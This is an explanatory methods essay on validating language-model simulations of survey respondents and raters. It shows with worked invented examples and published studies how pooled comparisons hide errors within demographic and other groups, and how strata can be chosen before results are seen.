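# Stratified validation of language-model simulations of human judgment

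## How a pooled comparison of simulated and human judgments misleads

A simulation of human judgment is a language model that researchers prompt or train to answer as people would. Usually they put a persona, a description of a person (age, education, party, sometimes much more), in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person. A digital twin is a persona based on one real respondent's data, typically earlier survey answers and interview transcripts (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*).

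Many simulations stand in for survey respondents. In a large project described in its *Methodology* (2026), Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, made a simulated twin of each of several thousand members of its panel of randomly selected adults, then gave the twins the members' questionnaires, one question at a time. Other researchers use a simulation as a pilot sample, to check question wording or generate hypotheses before they pay for fieldwork. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues class these uses as exploratory and ask for stronger evidence when a simulation replaces a human sample or forecasts what a population will do.

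Simulations can also serve as raters. A developer can ask a model whether people would find a chatbot's replies acceptable, then use its verdicts to score or train the chatbot. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how sharply pairs of worked maths answers differed. They checked the ratings against human annotators and reported a single correlation, 0.77.

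Validating a simulation requires a human benchmark, meaning real people's answers to the same questions. A pooled comparison combines all respondents and compares, for example, the percentage of people who accept a reply with the simulated percentage. A stratified comparison does this separately for each group, or stratum, which the researcher defines before the comparison. The stratum error is the simulated value minus the human value within that group.

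### The pooled error is a weighted sum

In a hypothetical case, a company wants a simulated panel to judge whether chatbot replies are acceptable, and it recruits 1,000 human raters as the benchmark. Each rater accepts or rejects one reply drawn at random from a common set. The raters fall into four groups in proportion to their shares of the population, and the simulated panel has the same make-up.

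| Group (all figures invented) | Population share | Human raters | Humans accept | Simulation accepts | Stratum error (points) | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 400 | 70% | 66% | −4 | −1.6 |
| B | 30% | 300 | 60% | 62% | +2 | +0.6 |
| C | 20% | 200 | 50% | 61% | +11 | +2.2 |
| D | 10% | 100 | 40% | 28% | −12 | −1.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.0 |

We treat the simulated percentages here as free of sampling noise. A model's answers vary from run to run, but extra runs are easy to add, and averaging them shrinks the variation. Averaging does not reduce the model's own error. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, an undated study by a survey vendor, increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 changed the error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

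The company that looks only at the bottom row sees a perfect match. To see why, write $w_g$ for the population share of group $g$, $s_g$ for its simulated value and $h_g$ for its human value. Each pooled figure is a weighted average, $S=\sum_g w_g s_g$ for the simulation and $H=\sum_g w_g h_g$ for the people. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$S-H=\sum_g w_g\,(s_g-h_g)=\sum_g w_g e_g ,$$

where $e_g$ is the stratum error. So the pooled error is the population-weighted sum of the stratum errors, signs included, and errors of opposite sign cancel. The triangle inequality (the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes) then gives

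$$|S-H|\;\le\;\sum_g w_g\,|e_g| .$$

The right-hand side is the weighted mean absolute stratum error. In the invented case it is 1.6 + 0.6 + 2.2 + 1.2 = 5.6 points, while the pooled error is zero. The two sides are equal only when no two groups have errors in opposite directions. The average group error can therefore be large even when the pooled error is small, but it cannot be smaller than the pooled error, so a large pooled error does prove that something is wrong in the groups.

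The identity holds only if the strata cover everybody exactly once and both sides use the same shares. If the simulated panel had 30 percent of its personas in group A and 20 percent in group D, its pooled figure would drop from 60 to 56.2 even if no persona answered differently. The total must also come from the same answers as the group figures. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model whose answers to three separate questions are 100 Black men, 102 other men, and 300 men in total. Digital twins avoid this problem because every twin has its own set of answers and the group results, as Pew Research Center points out, average out to the overall figures.

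The same algebra applies within each of these four groups. A stratum's error is itself pooled over any finer groups the stratum contains, so the simulation may look nearly right in group B only because errors in opposite directions cancel there.

### How much of an error is luck

The human percentages come from samples, and another 100 people from group D would not have accepted exactly 40 percent of the replies. The standard error measures this luck. It is the standard deviation that the percentage would show if the researcher repeated the survey many times with fresh people. For a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent answers it is

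$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

For group D that gives √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. For all 1,000 raters it gives 1.5 points.

A 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the researcher repeated the survey many times and built an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true population value. Weighting usually makes the interval wider than the simple formula gives. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a sampling error of plus or minus 1.4 points for a survey of 8,512 adults, while the simple formula gives 1.1 points when responses are evenly split.

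In the invented example, the interval for everyone is 57 to 63 percent, and the simulated 60 percent is at its center. But the interval for group C, 43.1 to 56.9 percent, excludes the simulated 61 percent, and the interval for group D, 30.4 to 49.6 percent, excludes the simulated 28 percent. The errors in groups A and B are small enough to be due to chance.

Chance error in the human sample also inflates the 5.6, because taking absolute values stops chance errors, as well as real ones, from cancelling. With these numbers of raters, even a flawless simulation would show, on average, a weighted mean absolute error of about 2.4 points (0.8 standard errors in each group, weighted by share). The invented simulation's error is clearly larger than that.

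### What the pooled figure hides

Offsetting errors are the plainest case. A simulated sample can match the population average while being wrong for every group in it, as Kutzner and colleagues note. It would be comforting to think of this as a rare coincidence, since four arbitrary errors seldom sum to zero. But there is a common kind of error that cancels by construction. Suppose the simulation has the overall average right and shrinks or stretches every group's distance from it by the same factor $\lambda$:

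$$s_g=H+\lambda\,(h_g-H).$$

The weighted distances from an average always sum to zero, so $S=H$ whatever $\lambda$ is. With $\lambda=0$ the model ignores the persona and answers 60 percent for everybody. The stratum errors are then −10, 0, +10 and +20, and the weighted mean absolute error is 8 points, but the pooled comparison shows no error. With $\lambda=2$ the model doubles every difference between the groups, and the pooled comparison still shows no error. Shrinkage, at least, occurs in practice. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found that models make groups look more alike than they are. Verasight's model pulled each party group towards an even split and was off by 6.6 points overall but by 10.4 to 13.8 within the groups.

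A pooled comparison can also hide an error in a small group without any cancellation, because the large groups outweigh it. Suppose the invented simulation is exactly right for A, B and C but still gives 28 percent for D. The pooled figure becomes 58.8, a miss of 1.2 points, which is well inside the interval from 57 to 63. The simulation would have to miss D by 30 points for that group alone to push the pooled figure to the edge of the interval. A larger pooled sample would be a poor fix, because the company would need about 6,400 raters before a 1.2-point miss reached the edge of the narrower interval, and it still would not know which group was responsible. The 100 raters it already has in group D are enough to put the simulated 28 percent outside D's own interval.

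A simulation can match a group's average while removing the disagreement within the group, which Kutzner and colleagues call flattening. In a variant of the invented case, there are ten replies and the simulation accepts exactly 40 percent for group D. The human raters in D split 40 to 60 on every reply, while the simulated raters all accept the same four replies and reject the other six. Both averages are 40 percent, but a developer who used the simulation to learn which replies divide people would be wrong about all ten. Comparing group averages does not catch this, so a check by stratum also has to compare how much raters in each group disagree about each reply.

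Comparing the total variance of simulated and human answers will not necessarily reveal this problem. Total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them, and a simulation can lose much of the first while exaggerating the second. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared each with that participant on 15 attitude questions. Measured relative to the total variance of human answers, the variance explained by the persona was 0.19 for people, 0.62 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Their figures also imply that Gemini's total variance was roughly nine tenths of the human total, but that the part the persona does not explain was only about 0.27, against 0.81 for people. Gemini's answers therefore lacked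 about two thirds of the disagreement found among people with the same description. Running the same persona repeatedly did not restore it, because the variance between runs was only 12 percent of the unexplained human variance.

Sometimes the loss is visible without splitting the data. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) includes a question on how well "keeps his promises" describes President Trump. Of US adults, 56 percent picked one of the two extreme answers, compared with 8 percent of the simulated twins.

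### Proposed causes

Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work at a company called Artificial Societies, propose three mechanisms to explain why a model would do better on pooled data than on the individual groups. They do not test these mechanisms, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

One proposal is that models learn population totals directly, for instance from published polls in their training data, without learning how groups differ. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, shows that a model can at least estimate the totals without simulating individuals. On three sets of questions from two published surveys, panels of simulated personas that chose from the answer options missed the human percentages by 12.39 points on average. When asked directly what percentage of the population would choose each option,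 the same models missed by 6.27 points and did better in all nine comparisons. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) likewise found that models reproduce a distribution of answers better when prompted for the distribution than for single answers.

Doudkin then computed previously unpublished results for three demographic groups. The better of two ways of questioning the personas was off by 7.65 points, while using the national table for every group was off by 7.00. This fits the proposal and runs against the interest of Doudkin, who declares a commercial stake in synthetic panels. But it covers only three groups, and an exploratory follow-up with thirty more found evidence of some knowledge of group differences. When the personas gave probabilities, they put the groups in partly the right order (typical correlations of 0.79 and 0.86 for two models, which Doudkin treats as upper bounds), but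 the levels were off by about 4.5 points.

Presidential approval poses the opposite problem for the proposal. Few totals are published more often, yet the twins in Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) put approval of Trump at 46 percent in both January and April 2026, when the real figures were 37 and 34 percent. Most of the error came from Republicans and people who lean Republican, 88 percent of whom approved in the simulation, compared with 72 and then 69 percent in reality. Perhaps the model had learned an old total (real approval was 47 percent in early 2025). Verasight came within 2.1 points on presidential approval and was off by as much as 12.8 points on questions that pollsters ask less often, as the proposal would predict. In Pew's case, the group errors were in the same direction, so they showed up in the pooled figure.

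Another possible cause is sparse training data on some groups. Kutzner and colleagues name older people, people with low incomes, speakers of less-represented languages and people who are seldom online. This is plausible, but it cannot explain every case. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) lists Republicans among the groups for whom synthetic surveys are especially error-prone, and a training corpus is unlikely to have little text by or about Republicans.

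The remaining proposal is that models have trouble imitating a person who does not know something. Kutzner and colleagues base this on an experiment by Senthil Kumar and colleagues, who told seven models to answer 100 school maths problems as a weak student would. Under a plain instruction, OpenAI's o1 stayed at 99 percent correct and GPT-4-turbo's score fell by 4.6 points, but GPT-4o's fell by 18.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 25. When the researchers had Claude review and revise its answers to fit the role, its score fell to 27 percent. The experiment covers only old models and a single subject, and even for those models it would be too strong to say that they cannot imitate a weak student.

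Newer evidence supports this. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), people chose "not sure" 16 percent of the time on opinion questions that offered it, while twins chose it 4 percent of the time, even though the prompt told the model that not knowing was realistic. On 13 factual questions, people were right about half the time and twins about 80 percent of the time. The twins almost never gave the confident wrong answers that people give, because the model nearly always chose "not sure" when it treated a persona as ignorant.

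This would matter for simulated raters whenever a chatbot's reply contains an error. People who do not notice the error may accept the reply, while the model, answering on their behalf, rejects it. If such people were common in group D of the invented case, the simulation would be too strict there, at 28 percent compared with 40 percent for the human raters.

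## What comparisons by group have found

Researchers who check a simulation group by group nearly always find larger errors within the groups than in the total. That alone means little, since the weighted average of the group errors can never be below the pooled error. The group results matter if they would change a decision to use the simulation, as when it looks good enough for everyone together but not for some group. If it has already failed for everyone together, the group results only show where it fails worst.

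### Errors by party and by sex

For its September 2026 study, Pew Research Center gave its twins unusually detailed personas. Each persona listed a panel member's demographics, party, past votes and 71 answers from an earlier survey of political attitudes. It also included a short commentary about the person that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote in the role of a social scientist. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered as these people on three questionnaires, from January 2026 (6,700 panel members), March (3,398) and April (4,981).

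Pew Research Center averaged the error over the questions in each survey, both for all adults and for each group. Across the three surveys, the average error for all adults was 12.4 points. Polls of this size have a margin of sampling error of around two points, so the error for all adults is enough to show that the simulation fails as a replacement for the human survey. The group results show how much error is missing from the figure for all adults.

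| Split | Average error in each group (points) | Simple average | Excess over the total of 12.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men 12.4, women 12.6 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| Education | High school or less 13.6, some college 12.7, college graduates 11.9 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| Age | 18–29 13.1, 30–49 12.7, 50–64 12.7, 65 and over 12.8 | 12.8 | 0.4 |
| Party (including people who lean to it) | Republicans 16.1, Democrats 13.6 | 14.9 | 2.5 |

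The last column roughly measures how much the groups' errors cancel. On some questions the twins' errors for Republicans and Democrats have opposite signs. Errors for men and women mostly run in the same direction on a given question, so splitting by sex adds almost nothing. A simple average ignores the exact sizes of the groups, but this hardly matters for party, because both parties' figures are above 12.4 and any weighted average of them would be too.

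Sampling noise also raises the group figures, because each group has fewer human respondents than the whole sample. Men and women each make up about half the sample, and so does each party, so noise should raise the figures for both splits by similar amounts. Splitting by sex adds only 0.1 point from noise and cancellation combined, so nearly all of the 2.5 points added by splitting by party must be real cancellation.

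Black adults had the second-highest error in the study, 15.1 points. Noise is a bigger concern for a smaller group, but it adds little to an average absolute error when the true errors are large. A more serious concern is that the group with the highest error changed from survey to survey. In March, when many of the questions were about international affairs and factual knowledge, the error was 18.5 points for Black adults, 16.6 for Republicans and 16.7 for Democrats. In April it was 12.7 for Black adults, 16.4 for Republicans and 11.9 for Democrats. A researcher with only the March survey would have concluded that party made no difference to accuracy.

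Individual questions show how the cancellation happens. The table gives the simulated percentage minus the real one for some of the current-events questions that Pew Research Center reports by party.

| Statement | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran | +10 | −9 | +29 |
| Confident that Trump can make good decisions on Iran | +10 | −3 | +23 |
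| The conflict will make the Iranian people worse off | +19 | +38 | −4 |
| Immigration officers may wear face coverings | −21 | −10 | −32 |
| People may film immigration officers | +12 | +11 | +12 |

On civilian casualties, the pooled error is 10 points, but the average error for the two parties is 19, because their errors partly cancel when pooled. The real gap between the parties was 46 points, but the twins produced one of 84. On the two items about immigration officers, the errors for both parties have the same sign, so they do not cancel. The twins narrowed the party gap on face coverings from 56 points to 34, so they do not always exaggerate partisanship.

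### A 55-point error in one group

Another question was about how likely people were to follow the World Cup. Among Hispanic adults, 42 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to, compared with 97 percent of their twins. Among everyone else, 25 percent of people and 22 percent of twins said so. Pew Research Center treats this as stereotyping, and the individual answers support that reading. Of the Hispanic adults, 28 percent chose "not at all likely", an answer the twins almost never gave.

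The stratum errors are +55 and −3 points. To combine them, take the Hispanic share of US adults as 17 percent, a round figure close to the true one:

$$0.17\times 55+0.83\times(-3)\approx 6.9 .$$

The pooled result would be about 35 percent in the simulation and 28 percent in reality. This 7-point miss would not stand out, because the simulation is off by 12 points on the average question. Most of the error disappears from the total because the group is small. Cancellation plays only a small part, since the slight understatement among other adults removes 2.5 of the 9.4 points that the Hispanic twins contribute.

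The group result for this question could well change a decision. A broadcaster might accept a 7-point miss in a rough national figure, but if it used the same simulation to plan coverage for Hispanic viewers, it would expect more than twice the real interest. The simulation also overstated how much Hispanic adults value the teaching of Spanish in schools, which 72 percent of the simulated adults called extremely important, compared with 32 percent of the real ones.

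### Acceptable totals, unacceptable groups

The Pew simulation did poorly even overall. Verasight offers a better test of whether comparisons by group can overturn a favorable overall result, though it sells surveys of human respondents and so has a commercial reason to find fault with simulations.

In its first study, in 2025, Verasight wrote personas for 1,500 of its own respondents and had an OpenAI model answer three questions for each. The pooled estimate of approval of President Trump was off by about 4 points, which Verasight considers only slightly worse than running a second survey. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, report that the average error for subgroups was more than 10 points, even on presidential approval. For Hispanic and Black respondents, it was roughly 15 points. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models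 Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, write that the error in that study could reach 30 points in the smallest subgroups.

The 30-point figure may be inflated by chance, since it is the largest of many errors and comes from the groups with the fewest people. A subgroup of 50 people has a standard error of about 7 points. But chance cannot plausibly explain an average error above 10 points across all the groups. In this case, checking by group does change the verdict, because the simulation was usable for the national approval figure but not for the breakdown by group.

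The company's next reports give no new figures by group. Morris and colleagues mention that errors by group were again larger but do not say by how much. Morris and Leff split their results by topic instead, finding an average error of 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

THESEUS, the strongest system the company could build, came out in June 2026. It starts with 1,000 records of real people from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Statistical models then fill in each person's likely party, ideology, past vote and news habits, using about 15,000 earlier interviews. Finally, GPT-5.4 estimates the probability that each simulated person would give each possible answer to each of 16 questions.

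The pooled error was 6.6 points. Errors ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 points across education groups and were mostly in the high single digits by race and age. The simple average for the three party groups (listed separately in the previous section) was 12.0 points, which is 5.4 points above the pooled error and more than twice the excess in the Pew study. Simulating more people did not reduce the party errors here either, and they stayed at around 11 points.

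Besides presidential approval, THESEUS came within about 2 points of the human total on voting intention for Congress, nearly as close as a repeat of the real survey would come. Verasight averages its group errors over all 16 questions, so we can't tell whether these two estimates are also accurate within each party.

Pew's twins mostly made the parties look further apart than they are, while THESEUS pulled each party toward an even split. Two differences in method might explain this, although neither organization has tested them. First, each of Pew's twins had to give one answer, while THESEUS recorded the probability of each answer. If a model puts the chance that a typical Republican approves of something at 70 percent, it may choose "approve" for almost every Republican, whereas recording the probability preserves the 70 percent. Second, Pew's personas described real people, while Verasight's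 statistical models predicted party, ideology and past vote separately. Separate predictions could easily produce too many Democrats who voted for Trump, and a model that based its answers on those personas would make the parties look too similar. As shown earlier, both kinds of distortion can cancel in the total.

### Model judges that pass on the whole pool

The invented company's problem is whether a model can stand in for people who rate chatbot replies, which is quite different from simulating survey answers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) addresses a much closer problem. It proposes a test of whether a model can replace one human annotator, and applies it both to a whole pool of annotators and to separate groups within it.

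The test draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's rating, and compares how well the raters agree before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The researchers repeat the comparison on 300 random resamples of the items. By default, the replacement may raise disagreement (1 minus alpha) by up to 10 percent, and the model passes if it stays within that limit in at least 95 percent of the resamples.

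The group test used DICES-350, a dataset of human judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations. The annotators' age, education, gender and race define 13 groups. Of the 11 models that Omar and colleagues tried on text, four passed on the whole pool of annotators, each with its best prompting technique: Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

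Three of the four models therefore passed the pooled test but failed when the results were separated by group, on a task very like the invented one. (Two of the six authors work at Google, which made the model that passed both tests and one of the three that failed by group.) The pooled test was also not especially demanding. Human agreement on this dataset was only 0.20, so disagreement was 0.80 and the test allowed a loss of 0.08, which would lower agreement to 0.12. With three raters, the model takes part in two of the three pairs, so it could roughly meet that limit even if its own agreement with people was only 0.08.

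The failures among Latinx annotators mean that the data did not show the models to be good enough, which is weaker than showing that they are worse than a human annotator. Even a good model is less likely to pass 13 tests than one. The three models were also compared with the same Latinx annotators, so an unrepresentative set of annotators would count against all of them at once. That could explain why all three failed in the same group, even though failures by pure chance would tend to scatter. A second sample of Latinx annotators would help to show whether the first was unrepresentative. The result comes from one of the paper's 20 datasets, the only one with a reported test by group.

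Omar and colleagues used simulated data to show why a pass on pooled ratings can mislead. They generated a larger and a smaller group of annotators who disagreed about the correct rating. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. Because the test draws human ratings from the whole pool, it mostly rewards agreement with the group that supplied most of them. Omar and colleagues recommend running a separate test for each group when a model should represent each group's perspective.

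### Groups too small to check

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* is by Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), who work at Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulations. Their commercial interest is the opposite of Verasight's, but their eleven tests include accuracy within groups. They apply the tests to nine models, using data from twenty human sources.

For questions with fixed answer options, their group test compares the percentage of people in a group who chose each option with the simulated percentage. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two sides to match. They then plot each model's overall error on a task against its error for the worst combination of question and group. This plot alone cannot show that a model simulates some group badly, because the worst of many combinations will nearly always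 look worse than the average, and the more combinations there are, the more likely it is that chance produced the worst one. They set no pass mark because they hold that tolerances depend on the use, so there is no overall pass or fail result for the group results to contradict.

Almost no comparisons by group were possible in two of the sources, because too few people in each group answered each question. Both sources are experiments on people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they read, run on the commercial survey panels Cint and Bovitz. Chidichimo and colleagues used 512 people from each panel, whose answers were spread over 80 variants of 20 questions. Only one of 400 combinations of question and group had enough respondents in the Cint data, and none did in the Bovitz data. The researchers leave accuracy by group largely unassessed in these two sources, which is right because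 a lack of data is not evidence for or against the simulation.

The shortage was partly deliberate, because the study capped most tasks at 512 people to limit the cost of running nine models. Pew Research Center also simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 people who answered its January survey because of cost. Simulated answers are cheap compared with interviews, but a detailed persona and a large model can make them expensive enough that researchers compare fewer people, which affects small groups first.

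### Evidence that gaps between groups can be small

Some results are more encouraging, including one of the first. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to US election surveys and reported that its answers followed human patterns within many subgroups. The same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared several models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups and found mismatches that persisted even when they told a model which group to answer for. In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers came close to human averages but varied too little, and that they shifted with the prompt and the date. Another 2024 paper introduced random silicon sampling, which draws personas at random from a group's demographic make-up. The method matched overall US opinion closely, but its accuracy for subgroups varied by group and topic. All of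 these studies used models that are now long out of date, and they are of interest today mainly because their results already differed on how well models match groups.

In August 2026 Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a study in *Nature* in which they used models to predict the effects of treatments in social science experiments. According to Chidichimo and colleagues, the predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but systematically overstated their size. In an earlier version of the study, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported broadly similar accuracy across demographic subgroups, which seems to contradict the survey results.

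A simulation can predict treatment effects accurately for a group while getting the group's levels wrong, because a treatment effect is a difference between two conditions. Suppose the simulated acceptance rate for an invented group D is 12 points too low, whatever reply the raters see. If a politer wording raises actual acceptance in D from 40 to 45 percent, the simulated rate rises from 28 to 33 percent. The simulation predicts the 5-point effect exactly but gets both levels wrong. Accuracy on effects could also be similar across groups because the treatment works about equally well on everybody. A model that ignored the persona entirely would then predict the effect equally well for every group, so similar accuracy would not be evidence that the model captures how the groups differ. A better test would use treatments that affect groups differently and check whether the simulation predicts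 the difference.

Park and colleagues make the best-known argument that richer personas help. They interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a model, and reported that accuracy differed less between racial and ideological groups than it did with purely demographic personas. Morris and colleagues are less impressed by the overall results, which they read as showing that the interviews improved predictions on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of social attitudes, but gave no significant advantage on personality questions or economic games. Their criticism does not extend to the finding of smaller gaps between groups.

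But errors can be similar across groups and still be large. Pew's twins were almost equally accurate for men and women, but they were off by more than 12 points for both.

It is also unclear whether extra detail generally improves predictions. Chidichimo and colleagues compared several kinds of persona for the same 430 people, measuring each person's error on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding earlier survey answers and a summary of the person's self-descriptions reduced the error of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.047 in one run and 0.041 in another. The same additions raised the error of Mistral Small by 0.015 and 0.012, but some questions went unanswered, so the direction of that change is uncertain. These figures are for individuals, and better individual predictions need not reduce the error in a group's average by the same amount, or at all.

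In the Pew study, detailed personas did not prevent large errors for Republicans.

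## Choosing the strata before seeing results

A comparison by group misses errors that cancel out within each group. If Pew Research Center had split its results by sex alone, it would have missed the twins' opposite errors for Republicans and Democrats. A researcher who picks the groups after seeing the results can, perhaps without meaning to, pick a split that makes the simulation look good, and a vendor of human surveys can pick one that makes it look bad. It is safer to choose the groups before seeing the results.

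### Starting from the decision

Kutzner and colleagues recommend choosing the groups based on the decision that the simulation will inform. The researcher writes down the decision and lists the groups of people it would affect differently.

Suppose the invented company plans to open its chatbot to people who have never used one, and wants the simulated panel to judge which replies are good enough. A confident mistake may mislead newcomers more easily than daily users, so the company asks its raters at recruitment how often they use chatbots. Group A uses them daily, B weekly, C rarely and D never.

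The company then adds groups that the model is likely to simulate poorly. Published comparisons are the best guide to which groups these are, such as political parties for US political questions and Latinx annotators for chatbot safety. The company also adds people who write little of the text that models learn from, which is a second reason to include group D.

By now the list is probably longer than the human sample can support. The company ranks the groups by how much harm an undetected error would do and keeps as many as it can, starting from the top. The number of raters a group needs depends on the error the company can tolerate, and every extra group adds a test that can raise a false alarm. If an important group is too small, the company can recruit more of its members and give them less weight in the total. The company should report the groups it drops as untested. Kutzner and colleagues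 also ask for a reason for each group on the list, and the company should publicly record the list and the reasons before the comparison.

Groups have to be defined so that both real people and simulated respondents can be assigned to them. A digital twin belongs to the same group as its real counterpart, even if the prompt never mentions the attribute that defines the group. For an invented persona, the researcher has to assign the attribute and will usually have to include it in the prompt. Otherwise the prompt would not indicate, for example, that the persona has never used a chatbot.

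### Which kinds of groups to use

Demographic groups are the usual strata, with good reason. Nearly every human survey records them, a census gives their population shares, and laws against discrimination refer to many of them. But these groups may have little to do with the decision.

Kutzner and colleagues illustrate this with an example, though they report no data for it. An electricity supplier considers a tariff that would encourage owners of electric cars to charge them when renewable power is plentiful. Owners with a private charger can easily change when they charge, while those who depend on public chargers often can't. Kutzner and colleagues therefore expect access to a private charger to be the most informative way to divide the owners. They advise choosing groups by what constrains people's behavior rather than by simple demographics, which also keeps the number of groups down.

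Suppose 60 percent of owners have a private charger, and 30 percent of them would change their hours, compared with 5 percent of the others. Overall, 20 percent of owners would change. A simulation that predicts 20 percent for every group matches the total, but it is 10 points too low for owners with a charger and 15 points too high for owners without one. If chargers are equally common at every age and age makes no other difference, a split by age will show no error, and the supplier will miss both of these. But existing surveys seldom record details like charger access, so the researcher usually has to ask about them.

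People with minority opinions are another candidate stratum, because a simulation can be equally accurate across demographic groups and still do badly for people with unusual views. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used the LISS panel, a long-running survey of randomly selected Dutch households. They built personas from people's background details and, in most versions, their answers before 2023, then had three models predict the same people's later answers. Accuracy hardly differed by gender, age or type of household, and the average group was within about 3 percent of the overall accuracy in every version. But when they sorted people by how common their answers were, accuracy fell steadily from the most ordinary respondents to the most unusual. This last comparison has a flaw, which the next part explains.

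Strata can also be questions or topics. The LISS personas came closest to the human answers on family, politics and religion, and were furthest off on personality, leisure and social life. Topic can affect accuracy more for some groups than for others, as the changing errors for Black adults in Pew Research Center's surveys suggest. The invented company might therefore check replies about health separately within group D. If each rater judges only one reply, dividing the replies into three kinds would leave about 33 raters in that group for each kind. If each rater judges several, the same raters can count towards every kind, but each rater's answers are not independent of one another.

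### Why the answers must not define the groups

Jia and colleagues measured how unusual people were using the same answers that the personas had to predict. That choice alone produces part of the decline in accuracy for more unusual people. A model that gives everybody the most popular answer will be right most often about people who give popular answers. Even a simulation that drew its answers at random from the correct distribution would match ordinary respondents more often than unusual ones. Some of the decline may be real, but we can't tell how much when people are sorted this way.

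The same problem occurs in forecasting, where judging forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes can make worse forecasts look better. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 outcomes and compared forecasts that were as good as the available information allowed with the same forecasts raised by 2.5 standard deviations. Over all outcomes, the average absolute error was 0.64 for the good forecasts and 2.51 for the biased ones. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, it was 1.35 for the good forecasts and 1.16 for the biased ones.

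The invented company would have this problem if it checked the simulation on "the replies that people disliked most". Suppose its common set holds 50 replies, 20 raters judge each one, and every reply has a true acceptance rate of 60 percent. The standard error of each reply's observed rate is then 11 points, so the five lowest-scoring replies will average about 41 percent by chance alone. A perfect simulation would predict 60 percent for each, so it would seem 19 points too lenient.

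The remedy for replies is to sort them by simulated value. Lerch and colleagues recommend this for forecasts, as does *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023). If the simulation is accurate, replies with a simulated acceptance rate of around 40 percent should have an average human acceptance rate of about 40 percent too.

To sort people into strata, the researcher can use an earlier wave of the survey or a separate question. Jia and colleagues could have measured how unusual each person was from their answers before 2023. The invented company could ask its raters to judge a few practice replies at recruitment and call the harshest quarter "strict". Some of these raters will have been harsh only by chance, so the group will include people who aren't usually strict, but that chance harshness won't carry over to their ratings of the real replies.

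Predicting who is strict can bring the problem back. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) examines a common practice in policy trials, in which researchers use the untreated participants to predict who would do badly without help, then estimate the policy's effect on those people. The estimate is biased because the prediction partly fits chance variation in the results of the untreated participants, who also serve as the comparison group. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the bias can be substantial with samples of around 1,000, the size of the invented panel. One solution is to predict each person's result from a model fitted without that person's data.

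### Failures that appear only in combinations

A simulation can be accurate for men, women, younger people and older people, and still be wrong for young men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case, in which a classifier gives a positive result to Black men and white women and to nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, half of each sex and half of each race get a positive result, so the classifier looks fair when either attribute is checked alone. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering.

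The same thing could happen within group B of the invented panel, where the simulation is only 2 points too high. Suppose group B's 300 raters divide equally by age and sex.

| Stratum error in group B (points, invented) | Under 45 | 45 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +14 | −10 | +2 |
| Women | −10 | +14 | +2 |
| Everyone in B | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Splitting by age alone or sex alone gives an error of +2 points in every group. With 75 raters in each combination of age and sex, the standard error is about 5.7 points, so an error of 14 points is larger than chance usually produces.

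Kearns and colleagues found similar though less extreme failures in classifiers trained on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfied the test for single attributes but failed it for combinations. If a developer removes the errors for each attribute separately, any remaining error must be in the combinations. A simulation would have the same risk if its developer tuned it to match published results by age and by sex separately. There is little evidence on how common such failures are in simulations that have not been tuned this way.

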